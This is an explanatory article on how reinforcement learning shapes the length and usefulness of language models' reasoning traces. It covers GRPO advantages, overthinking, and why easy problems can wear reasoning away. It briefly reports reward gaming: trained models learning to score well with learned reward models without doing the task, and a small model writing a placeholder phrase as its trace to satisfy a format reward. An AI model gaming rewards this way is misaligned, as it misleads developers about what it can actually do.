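# Why language models skip reasoning on easy problems, and how training affects their robustness to flawed reasoning

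## How models are trained to reason before they answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. An answer given without a trace is called a direct answer. Training determines how long the trace is and how much the answer depends on it. A model trained mostly on problems it already gets right gains little from writing a trace, so it can end up reasoning very little. It also gets little practice at correcting a flawed trace, because few traces go wrong on easy problems.

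Reasoning models reached the public with o1, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released a comparable model and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, reasoning had become a standard part of model releases by 2026. Customers cannot turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026. The model determines when and how much to think, and a request to disable thinking returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

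### Question, trace and answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, use as their starting point:

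π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the response tokens, and π is the model's distribution, called the policy in reinforcement learning.

A reasoning model's response can be divided into a reasoning trace and an answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) calls the trace z and the answer a. Given a prompt x, the model first samples z from π(z|x), then samples a from π(a|x, z). The same network, with the same weights, does both. The trace can affect the answer because it is already part of the text when the model computes the answer's first token.

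The chance of a right answer is then an average over all the traces the model might write. Suppose that 80% of a model's traces for a problem set up the equation correctly and lead to the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 20% set it up wrongly and lead to the right answer 5% of the time. The model gets the problem right in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of attempts. This is the pass rate, p. It depends on both the model and the problem, and it changes as the model is trained.

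Many models put the reasoning trace between a pair of tags. Raschka says the tags let software separate the trace from the answer but don't improve the reasoning itself, and that a model trained without them would probably score about the same.

### Why one model writes good and bad traces

The model gives each candidate token a raw score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The sampling temperature, T, divides the scores before that step. If only two tokens have a real chance of being picked and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of the probability at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software picks the top token every time, so the response stops varying.

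Most of the variation between traces comes from a small share of the tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems at temperature 1 and measured its uncertainty, as entropy, at more than a million token positions. At about half of them, entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. These tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of formulas or code. The most uncertain fifth had entropy above 0.672 and included many words that open a new line of argument, such as "however", "suppose", "since" and "wait". Wang and colleagues call these tokens forks. Lowering the temperature only at the forks reduced accuracy more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at the forks did much less damage than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense.

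A fork matters because the rest of the trace depends on it. If one sample continues with "suppose n is even" and another with "factor the left side", the two traces may have little in common from there on, and one may lead nowhere. On the AIME, a math contest, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem and 83% with the most common answer among 64 samples, an improvement that is possible only if the samples disagree on some problems.

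### Supervised fine-tuning on written traces

One way to get a model to write traces is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example questions with traces and answers, then adjust the model's weights so that each token of an example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The traces may come from people or from another model, and developers usually filter out bad ones.

The method is stable and takes little compute, but it has two limits. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that it teaches a specific response, whereas reinforcement learning can also show a model which responses to avoid. The method also trains the model only on continuing text it did not write, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

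DeepSeek-AI skipped supervised fine-tuning for an experimental model, R1-Zero, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The experiment worked, but the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released R1, the company therefore started by fine-tuning on thousands of example traces in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on a large set of examples that included filtered samples from the model itself, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Later recipes differ in their details but still put fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Raschka, for example, describes DeepSeek V4's reasoning modes as the product of these two stages in that order.

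### Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own traces and the training program scores the results. For each training question the model samples a trace and an answer. A checker then compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward R of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This is an outcome reward: it depends on a and ignores z. The objective is the expected reward,

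J = E[R(a)], with x drawn from the training set, z from π(z|x) and a from π(a|x, z).

For a reward of 0 or 1, J is the average pass rate over the training questions. J can also be defined with other rewards, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues test one based on the log-probability of the reference answer. A second model can also score every step of the trace, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did in some experiments. DeepSeek-AI decided against learned scoring models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, the trained model tends to learn to score well without doing the task well.

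The checker returns only a number, so there is no direct way to compute how each weight in the network contributed to it. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by working with the probability of the sampled text:

∇J = E[R(a) · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(a|x, z))]

Each ∇log term is the direction to change the weights to make that piece of text more probable. The reward multiplies both terms, so a right answer makes both the trace and the answer more probable.

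With rewards of 0 and 1, this formula would reinforce correct samples, and wrong ones would have no effect. In practice, developers first subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward for the question. The result is the advantage, A, which measures how much better or worse the sample did than the baseline. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline makes updates less noisy without changing the expected update. Training then makes a sample's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

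In the simplest methods, every token in a response gets the same advantage. An update on a correct response therefore raises the probability of every step in it, including both an arithmetic slip and its correction ten lines later. If a wrong response has nine sound steps and one error, the update lowers the probability of all ten. Only over many samples does training favor the useful steps, as those that appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones become more likely on balance. Much of this signal seems to come from the tokens where the model is most uncertain about how to continue. When Wang and colleagues applied the update only to the most uncertain 20% of tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did when trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME.

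This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the samples come from the model being trained, so the data change as the model does. In most runs, some samples are slightly out of date. R1-Zero generated 8,192 responses at a time and then trained on them in 16 batches, so the last batch came from a version of the model 15 updates old. The training program corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. It also clips that ratio to limit how far a batch can move the model.

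R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, each with 16 samples at T = 1 for each of 32 questions. Its responses also grew much longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in length to the model's own adaptation, but that is only part of the explanation, because both length and accuracy jumped when the developers doubled the maximum response length at update 8,200. The developers also prompted the model to reason first and rewarded it for placing its reasoning between tags, with the same weight as the reward for accuracy. The run is good evidence that reinforcement learning can lengthen and improve reasoning traces, but weaker evidence that a reward for right answers alone would get a model to start writing them.

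### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The remaining question is where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

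A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right seven times. The mean reward is 7/8 = 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 0.33. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.125/0.33 ≈ +0.38. The wrong one gets −0.875/0.33 ≈ −2.65. (Some programs use a slightly larger standard deviation, with the correction for small samples that *SPPO* (2026) includes, and would give +0.35 and −2.47.)

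The general formulas follow in one step, because rewards of 0 and 1 with mean p have variance p(1 − p). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives them:

- for a right response, A = √((1 − p)/p)
- for a wrong response, A = −√(p/(1 − p))

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the same result for a finite group, with p as the share of right responses in it. For a group of eight the values are:

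| Right out of 8 | Advantage of a right response | Advantage of a wrong response | √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore gets a strong push upwards, and a rare failure on an easy one gets a strong push downwards. The two sides always balance, so seven right responses at +0.38 cancel one wrong response at −2.65. The last column gives the weight on each side, averaged over the group. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives this quantity as the weight of the whole question in training. It is highest when the model gets half its attempts right and falls to zero when it gets all or none of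 them right.

Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable because, as Lambert notes, it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. A question with seven right responses out of eight then carries 44% of the weight of one with four right, compared with 66% under the standard formula. However, this also reduces the weight of a single success on a very hard question, which may be the most useful sample in the batch. The original objective also averages over the tokens of each response, which introduces a separate bias related to length.

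Neither version provides a training signal when every response in a group is right. Every reward then equals the mean of 1, so all eight advantages are zero, even if one response is a bare guess and another contains two pages of careful checking. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Bounhar and colleagues give this lack of signal as the reason developers often remove very easy problems from training. Such groups are common even on problems the model sometimes gets wrong. At a pass rate of 90%, 43% of groups of eight are entirely right, and at 99%, 92% are. Larger groups help somewhat. At a pass rate of 90%, 19% of groups of sixteen are entirely right.

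## What counts as skipping reasoning, and when it does no harm

The missing training signal on problems that a model always gets right matters only if the model needs its reasoning trace to solve them. On many questions, answering directly saves time and computation with almost no loss of accuracy, but on others, a model that skips its reasoning loses most of its ability to solve the problem.

### Four behaviors that look alike

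Most simply, a model skips reasoning when it answers without writing out any reasoning first. The term can also mean that the model writes a short reasoning trace, a long one that the answer does not depend on, or one that ends too early. Researchers can see a trace's length in the response, but to learn whether the answer depends on the trace, they have to alter or remove it and see whether the answer changes. To judge whether a trace ended too early, they need to know how often the model would have been right if it had continued.

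The table shows how each behavior might look on an addition problem, a fact question and a logic puzzle. The fact question, about where the band Oasis played its first show, comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026).

| Behavior | 48 + 37 | Where did Oasis first play? | Seat eight guests using twelve clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | Almost always right | Right less often than with a trace | Little better than a guess |
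| Short trace | One line is plenty | A few related facts may bring up the answer | Enough only if the clues settle the seats quickly |
| Long trace the answer does not depend on | Ten rechecks of 85 | A page of remarks around a venue the model would have named anyway | Pages of work, but the same seating without them |
| Stopping too early | Hardly possible | The first plausible venue, with no further search | Three guests placed, five guessed |

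*Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual terms for misjudging how much reasoning a problem needs. Underthinking means stopping too early on a hard problem, and overthinking means writing far more than an easy problem needs.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) distinguishes a missing reasoning trace from one that ends too early. Sheikh trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to competition math problems, then gave it 20 updates of ordinary instruction tuning at three times the earlier learning rate. Afterward, the model no longer started a trace on its own, and it solved at most about a third of the test problems. When Sheikh inserted the opening tag to start the trace, the model solved 94.7%. So the model could still reason, and skipping the trace had lowered its score by about 60 points.

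A second version of the model was trained on a few hundred solutions about eight times each, instead of on thousands of solutions once. After 20 updates on puzzles with only the answers as targets, it often stopped after a few lines even when Sheikh inserted the tag. Its median response was 103 tokens long and it solved 22.5% of the problems, compared with 1,294 tokens and 94.8% for the version that had seen each solution once. Five updates of fresh reasoning training restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

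### Three meanings of "easy"

Skipping should do least harm on easy problems, but researchers use "easy" in three senses:

- The model has a high pass rate. Singh and colleagues sort training problems into easy, medium and hard on this basis.
- The solution takes few steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define a problem's complexity as the smallest number of basic steps in any valid solution. In general nobody can compute this number, because that would mean ruling out every shorter solution.
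- The model can solve the problem with no written steps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, call a problem one-pass solvable if the model puts the highest probability on the right option as soon as it has read the question.

Whether a problem can be solved in one pass depends on the model, as pass rate does. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DyCon* that a problem may take a 1.5-billion-parameter model many written steps and a 32-billion-parameter model almost none.

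Yang and colleagues also built a task in which a log records a user joining and leaving projects, mixed with entries about other users, and the model must choose which projects the user belongs to at the end. With 16 changes to follow, Qwen3.8-27B was right 100% of the time when it could write a trace and 77% of the time when it had to choose immediately. The trace therefore added 23 percentage points, which anyone who judged the task easy from the pass rate with a trace alone would miss.

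Irrelevant records that resemble the relevant ones can make written steps necessary, even when the number of steps stays the same. Yang and colleagues gave the same kind of log to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of options without writing any text. With 16 changes to combine, Jev got 61% right. When the researchers deleted the other users' entries, it got 100% right with the same number of changes. The log's length did not cause the errors, because with the user's entries grouped at the end, Jev scored 64% when the rest of the log was about other users and 99% when it was essay text of the same length.

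Fact questions are the reverse case, with few steps but a low pass rate. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions that mostly ask for a single fact, and all three found more right answers with reasoning on. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* likewise found that frontier models needed thinking to recall 10–20% of facts.

Part of the benefit of reasoning on fact questions doesn't depend on the trace's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the traces of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to be useful, although results on the first set got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. Real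 traces did better than filler, largely because they contained related facts that led to the answer. So even when a model doesn't need the particular words in its trace, it may still do worse without a trace.

### The gain from reasoning and what it costs

The gain from reasoning is the difference that a trace makes to accuracy, for a given model and problem:

gain = accuracy with a trace − accuracy of a direct answer

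Suppose a right answer is worth V, each token costs c, and the reasoning trace adds n tokens. Skipping reasoning is a mistake only when V × gain is greater than c × n, where gain is how much reasoning raises the probability of a right answer. If the gain is zero or negative, skipping is right whatever the tokens cost.

Models with a thinking mode that users can turn on and off make it possible to estimate the gain. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, ran such models both ways on a set of simple questions and a set of hard ones. A typical simple question asks for the length in centimeters of a steel rod one meter long. The hard set contains puzzles, graph problems and competition math. Dividing the extra tokens by the gain gives the price of one additional right answer:

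| Model and questions | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Gain (points) | Extra tokens per question | Extra tokens per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, simple | 95.9% | 98.1% | 2.2 | 1,588 | about 72,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, hard | 14.0% | 47.7% | 33.7 | 11,635 | about 35,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple | 97.4% | 99.3% | 1.9 | 706 | about 37,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, hard | 32.1% | 58.3% | 26.2 | 11,806 | about 45,000 |

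Qwen3-8B needs twice as many tokens to get one more right answer on simple questions as on harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4 needs slightly fewer on simple questions, because it writes much shorter traces for them. A gain of two points may therefore be worth the tokens for a question about a drug dose, but not in a casual chat.

The contrast between the two sets comes partly from how Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a simple question only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered it correctly all eight times. They kept a type of puzzle only if a small model with thinking on beat a much larger one with thinking off by more than 10 points. Turning thinking off also doesn't guarantee a direct answer. Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 2,223 tokens on the hard questions, so it could have done some of its reasoning in the visible response. The gain from thinking over a truly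 direct answer is probably larger than 33.7 points.

### What happens when a reasoning model has to stop early

Another way to estimate the gain is to interrupt a model that normally reasons. Tu and colleagues did this by inserting a statement that the thinking is finished, followed by the closing tag, either before the trace begins or after its first step. The table compares the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the 2025 AIME, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

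| Model | Interruption | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 95.9% (1,494) | 76.7% (22,708) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Before the trace | 95.0% (1,137) | 73.3% (19,177) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | After the first step | 93.8% (431) | 50.0% (13,506) |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 96.3% (1,693) | 70.0% (16,613) |
| Qwen3-14B | Before the trace | 94.9% (260) | 23.3% (5,115) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 90.6% (1,214) | 36.7% (15,245) |
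| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before the trace | 82.1% (242) | 23.3% (4,385) |

The two Qwen3 models lost at most 2.1 points on GSM8K but as many as 46.7 on the AIME, where Qwen3-14B fell from 76.7% to 30.0% on the 2024 problems. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, but these losses are far too large to be noise. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 8.5 points on GSM8K, which suggests that GSM8K is not equally easy for all models.

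The token counts show that the models did not answer directly. Qwen3-4B-Thinking mostly ignored the statement when it came before the trace, and even after the later interruption it wrote more than 13,000 tokens per AIME problem. On GSM8K, 260 tokens is enough for a short worked solution. The experiment is good evidence that short traces are enough for grade-school problems, but it does not show that these models could do without one.

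Yang and colleagues came closer to testing direct answers, because Jev cannot write anything before it chooses. They collected real decision questions, such as sorting a bank customer's message by topic or applying a policy to a case, and kept 738 with reliable answers. Qwen3.8-27B got 646 of these right in one pass, and the researchers classed the other 92 as needing reasoning. Jev answered 97.5% of the 646 correctly and 74% of the 92. Its accuracy was 99% on questions where Qwen needed fewer than 250 thinking tokens and 50% where Qwen needed more than 4,000. About seven in eight of these decisions therefore needed no written steps, though the split is rough because Qwen must have guessed some of the 646 correctly.

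They also checked whether learning to reason improves a model's direct answers, and in this experiment it did not. They trained the same kind of decision model from a base model and from a version that had already learned to think before answering. Neither decision model could write a reasoning trace. On the real decisions, they scored 87.2% and 87.4% respectively at 4 billion parameters, and both scored 90.1% at 9 billion. On the log task, the models that had learned to reason did worse.

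### Overthinking

Most complaints about reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 were that they reasoned too much on easy problems. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) includes a response in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, gives 13 solutions to the same problem. Both QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 tended to produce more solutions per response on easier test sets. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, a news report on ByteDance research, describes a model that reached the right answer after 500 tokens and used another 452 to check and rephrase it. In more than half of the correct responses to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the right answer appeared well before the end of the trace.

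A trace with more rounds is not necessarily longer. Models write less on easy problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote about 1,500 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 23,000 on the harder 2025 AIME. But models often still write more than they need on easy problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimated the best length for MATH-500 at 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

The same paper found that accuracy falls in very long traces. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was right 54.2% of the time when its trace ran to 6,000–8,000 tokens and 47.3% when it ran to 12,000–16,000. Some of this drop could be because harder problems lead to longer traces. The extra length probably also lowers accuracy itself, since accuracy fell similarly, from 53.8% to 48.2%, when the researchers forced the model to continue.

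Reasoning makes models do worse on some questions. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) asked models questions that have no determinate answer, where the correct response is to recognize that. Models did so 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% of the time when told to reason at the greatest length. On comparison questions that did have an answer, telling models to reason changed their accuracy by less than two points.

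Reasoning also doesn't always help more as problems get harder. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on the simpler tests, and long reasoning did harm only on the more complex ones. In math, by contrast, reasoning helps most on the hardest problems.

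Models may also reason too little when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. GPT-OSS-20B improved by 1.1 points on one set of fact questions and 1.3 on another, while the instruction did not help on math problems. The paper's hypothesis is that reinforcement learning had already taught the models to reason well in math. The effect is small, but it fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a reasoning trace can help models answer even questions with no steps to work out.

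### Do models reason more on easy problems than on hard ones?

The Decoder's headline, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, is a stronger claim than that models overthink. The results in the paper the article covers, by Zhang and colleagues, are more mixed than the headline suggests.

The paper's opening example compares three tasks for DeepSeek-R1: a sum, a squaring problem, and a combination of the two. R1 wrote about 300 more tokens for the squaring problem alone than for the combination, and was 12.5% less accurate on it. (The Decoder's text attributes the lower accuracy to the combined task, which reverses the result.)

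Zhang and colleagues propose two "laws" for an ideal reasoning model. The length of its trace should grow in proportion to the minimum number of steps a problem needs, and its accuracy should fall exponentially with that number. The second law follows if each step succeeds independently with the same probability and one failure ruins the answer. If each step had a 99% chance of success, accuracy would be about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Nobody can measure the minimum number of steps directly, so they tested two consequences of the laws.

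One consequence is that harder problems should get longer traces. The researchers wrote 40 questions in math, science, language and code and made 30 versions of each, with version N requiring N rounds of the same operation. They measured how closely trace length followed N, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the order matches perfectly. Nine of the ten models scored at least 0.967. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, scored 0.875 overall but −0.346 on the language questions, where it tended to write less as the task got longer. So almost all the models wrote more on harder versions of the same problem, contrary to the headline.

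The other consequence is that two unrelated questions asked together should take as many tokens as the two asked separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 250 pairs from MATH-500:

deviation = Σ|C₁₂ − (C₁ + C₂)| / Σ(C₁ + C₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the average trace lengths for the separate questions, and C₁₂ is the average for the pair. The deviation was between 32% and 53% for the ten models, including two trained to control the length of their traces. This suggests that models are inconsistent about how much they write. But the formula doesn't distinguish traces that are too long from traces that are too short, and random variation also affects the result because each average comes from only eight samples. The result therefore cannot show that models write more for the easier problem.

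The researchers attribute the deviation to training data that follows no rule for how long a trace should be. They did not test this explanation directly, but they tried a remedy. They took pairs of questions, along with a question combining each pair, and had a larger model write eight responses to each of the three. From the correct responses, they chose one per question so that the response to the combined question was as close as possible in length to the other two together. They then fine-tuned four smaller models on the chosen responses. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the deviation fell from 53% to 31%.

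Accuracy also rose, by up to 11.2 points according to The Decoder. That figure is for Phi-4-mini-reasoning on the 2024 AIME, where it went from 32.5% to 43.7%. Most of that gain came from training on the larger model's correct solutions, whatever their length. A control version trained on correct responses picked at random reached 40.0%, and the remaining 3.7 points amount to about one AIME problem. Across six test sets, the four models gained 3.2 to 5.0 points on average, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 for the controls. Choosing consistent lengths therefore seems to add one to three points, which is useful but much less than 11.2.

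### "Lazy reasoning" is something else

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-CORE*, use "lazy reasoning" to mean long traces that get little done, rather than skipped reasoning. They studied tasks in which a model has to call outside software over several turns of a conversation. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each task 20 times and sorted the parts of its traces into breaking down the task, reflecting on errors, checking results, and drawing inferences. Compared with its traces on math problems, those for the multi-turn tasks contained a lot of reflection and very little breaking down of the task. They classed a trace as lazy if its token count and amount of reflection passed certain thresholds.

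A model that skips reasoning may need to write more, but Qwen3-8B already wrote plenty and needed a plan. Its accuracy improved when Xu and colleagues told it to divide the task into steps and carry them out in order. After they fine-tuned it on its own traces from tasks divided this way and then trained it with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the multi-turn tasks rose from 33.0% to 63.8%.

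## Why a reward for right answers does not by itself require reasoning

An outcome reward is the same whether a right answer follows ten pages of reasoning or none. Whether a model keeps reasoning under such a reward depends on how much its traces raise the chance of a right answer, and on whether anything in training makes long responses earn less. The argument that easy problems wear reasoning away has four steps:

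1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. On easy problems, a direct answer is nearly always right.
3. Reasoning tokens therefore earn almost no extra reward on those problems.
4. Even a small length cost, meaning anything in training that makes longer responses earn less, can then decide whether the reasoning survives.

Each step is open to objection, and the objections narrow the range of cases that the argument covers.

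### The reward depends only on the answer

Many developers reward more than the answer. DeepSeek-AI, for example, also rewarded R1-Zero for using thinking tags. But this kind of reward is for the presence of a trace, regardless of what the trace contains. An instruction to reason has the same weakness. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a prompt that showed the desired layout, with the placeholder "reasoning process here" between the tags. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B was writing those three words as its trace.

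A stronger objection is that when a right answer depends on good reasoning, rewarding the answer also makes the good reasoning more probable. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that this can be enough to teach a model to reason. Their model gets a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, and must name the last point on the starting point's chain. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step for chains of every length, but even a one-layer transformer can do it by writing out the points one at a time. They show that a simplified one-layer model learns this step-by-step method from a reward on the last point alone, if it starts with a slight preference for moving forward along the chain and its training includes enough short problems.

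They also prove that a model can earn almost the full reward with arbitrarily long traces. Such a model moves back and forth along the right chain, mostly backward, until it happens to reach the end. In practice, training favored efficient traces. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a similar task with chains of equations, 98 of 100 sampled correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed the values in order. So an outcome reward can produce efficient reasoning without a penalty for length, at least on a task that the model cannot do without reasoning.

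### On easy problems, a direct answer is nearly always right

This step is true only if "easy" means that the model can solve the problem with no written steps. Such problems are a smaller group than those the model usually gets right. For example, tracking a user's projects through a log looked easy for Qwen3.8-27B by pass rate, yet the trace added 23 points.

Short problems that do need a few steps can be essential for learning to reason. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' task, an untrained model on a long chain almost always jumps off course before reaching the end and is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so the quality of its individual steps has almost no effect on the reward. If training contains only long chains, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. On a short chain, a few good steps are enough to raise the reward,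 and the model can then use the same steps on long chains. The researchers found a similar benefit from simple problems when they trained the Qwen model on arithmetic.

The two results are compatible because a reward for right answers can teach a model to write out steps for a problem that takes three of them, without giving it a reason to do so for a problem that takes none.

### Reasoning there earns almost no extra reward

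In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) work out how quickly reasoning becomes more common when it does help. Their main task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. They first trained transformers on a mixture of bare answers and answers with every intermediate step. The models learned to solve the task step by step but could only guess when they answered directly, so their long responses were almost always right and their short ones were right half the time.

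Suppose that a share p of the responses are long, and that each round of reinforcement learning consists of keeping the correct responses and training on them. All the long responses stay, but only half of the short ones do. The new share of long responses is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long response in every round, so a 25% share of long responses rises to 40%, 57% and then 73%. In the experiments with 50 bits, models trained on data with 25% long examples still scored about 50% after millions of sequences when they always picked the most probable token. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% after relatively few samples, and their responses grew from one token to 50. The result was similar when Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school math with traces in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning soon made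 the responses longer and matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on full traces.

The same calculation shows why reasoning spreads slowly on easy problems. Each round multiplies the odds of a long response by the ratio of the model's accuracy with a reasoning trace to its accuracy without one. If those accuracies are 99% and 98%, the ratio is about 1.01, and the odds take about 68 rounds to double. The reward still favors reasoning, but so weakly that almost any other influence on length could outweigh it.

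GRPO partly offsets this weakness because it heavily penalizes rare failures, which are more likely when the model answers directly. On a problem with a pass rate of 98.5%, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.12, so dividing by it turns a gain of 0.01 into about 0.08. But the division also magnifies any length penalty by the same factor.

### A small length cost can decide the outcome

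In GRPO, a group in which every response is right provides no learning signal unless the reward includes a length penalty. Suppose all eight responses are right, four of them have a reasoning trace, and a trace lowers the reward by 0.06. The rewards are then 0.94 for the responses with a trace and 1 for the others. The mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so GRPO gives each response with a trace an advantage of −1 and each direct answer an advantage of +1.

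The size of the length penalty hardly matters here. A penalty of 0.0006 would give the same advantages, apart from the effect of the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. On problems that the model always gets right, the responses' rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation, which scales them up even when they are tiny.

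Not every developer penalizes length, and without a length cost, training on average never discourages reasoning as long as traces help at all. The conclusion therefore depends on how the cost compares with the gain from reasoning over the whole training set. A toy model can make this comparison concrete.

### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. It reasons with probability q and otherwise answers directly. Reasoning raises its accuracy by g, the gain from reasoning, and costs it c in reward. The expected reward is then

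J = (accuracy of a direct answer) + q(g − c)

Training changes q through a score, θ, for starting a trace rather than an answer. With two options, the softmax gives q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the slope of the expected reward is

dJ/dθ = q(1 − q)(g − c)

This is the push on q, and its direction depends on whether the gain is larger than the cost. The factor q(1 − q) affects only the speed. It is largest when the model reasons half the time. It is about 25 times smaller when the model reasons 99% of the time, because training then has few direct answers to compare with the traces.

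Researchers have used equations of this kind for real methods. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) derives one for a model that chooses among reasoning patterns with different success rates. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) derives a version for competing solution strategies, in a form biologists call replicator dynamics.

Suppose that g is 0.01 on easy problems and 0.50 on hard ones, and that c is 0.06 on both. If the model cannot distinguish easy problems from hard ones, it has a single q for all of them, and only the average gain matters. If a share e of the problems is easy, the average gain is 0.01e + 0.50(1 − e), or 0.50 − 0.49e.

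| Share of easy problems | Average gain | Average gain minus cost | Reasoning with the cost | Reasoning with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.255 | +0.195 | Survives | Survives |
| 80% | 0.108 | +0.048 | Survives | Survives |
| 90% | 0.059 | −0.001 | Dies out very slowly | Survives |
| 95% | 0.035 | −0.026 | Dies out | Survives |
| 99% | 0.015 | −0.045 | Dies out | Survives |

The break-even point is e = 0.44/0.49, or about 90% easy problems. Above it, the model stops reasoning on every problem, including the hard ones, where reasoning raises accuracy by 50 points. This loss would be hard to see in the average score on the training problems, which falls by only about 3.5 points when 95% of them are easy.

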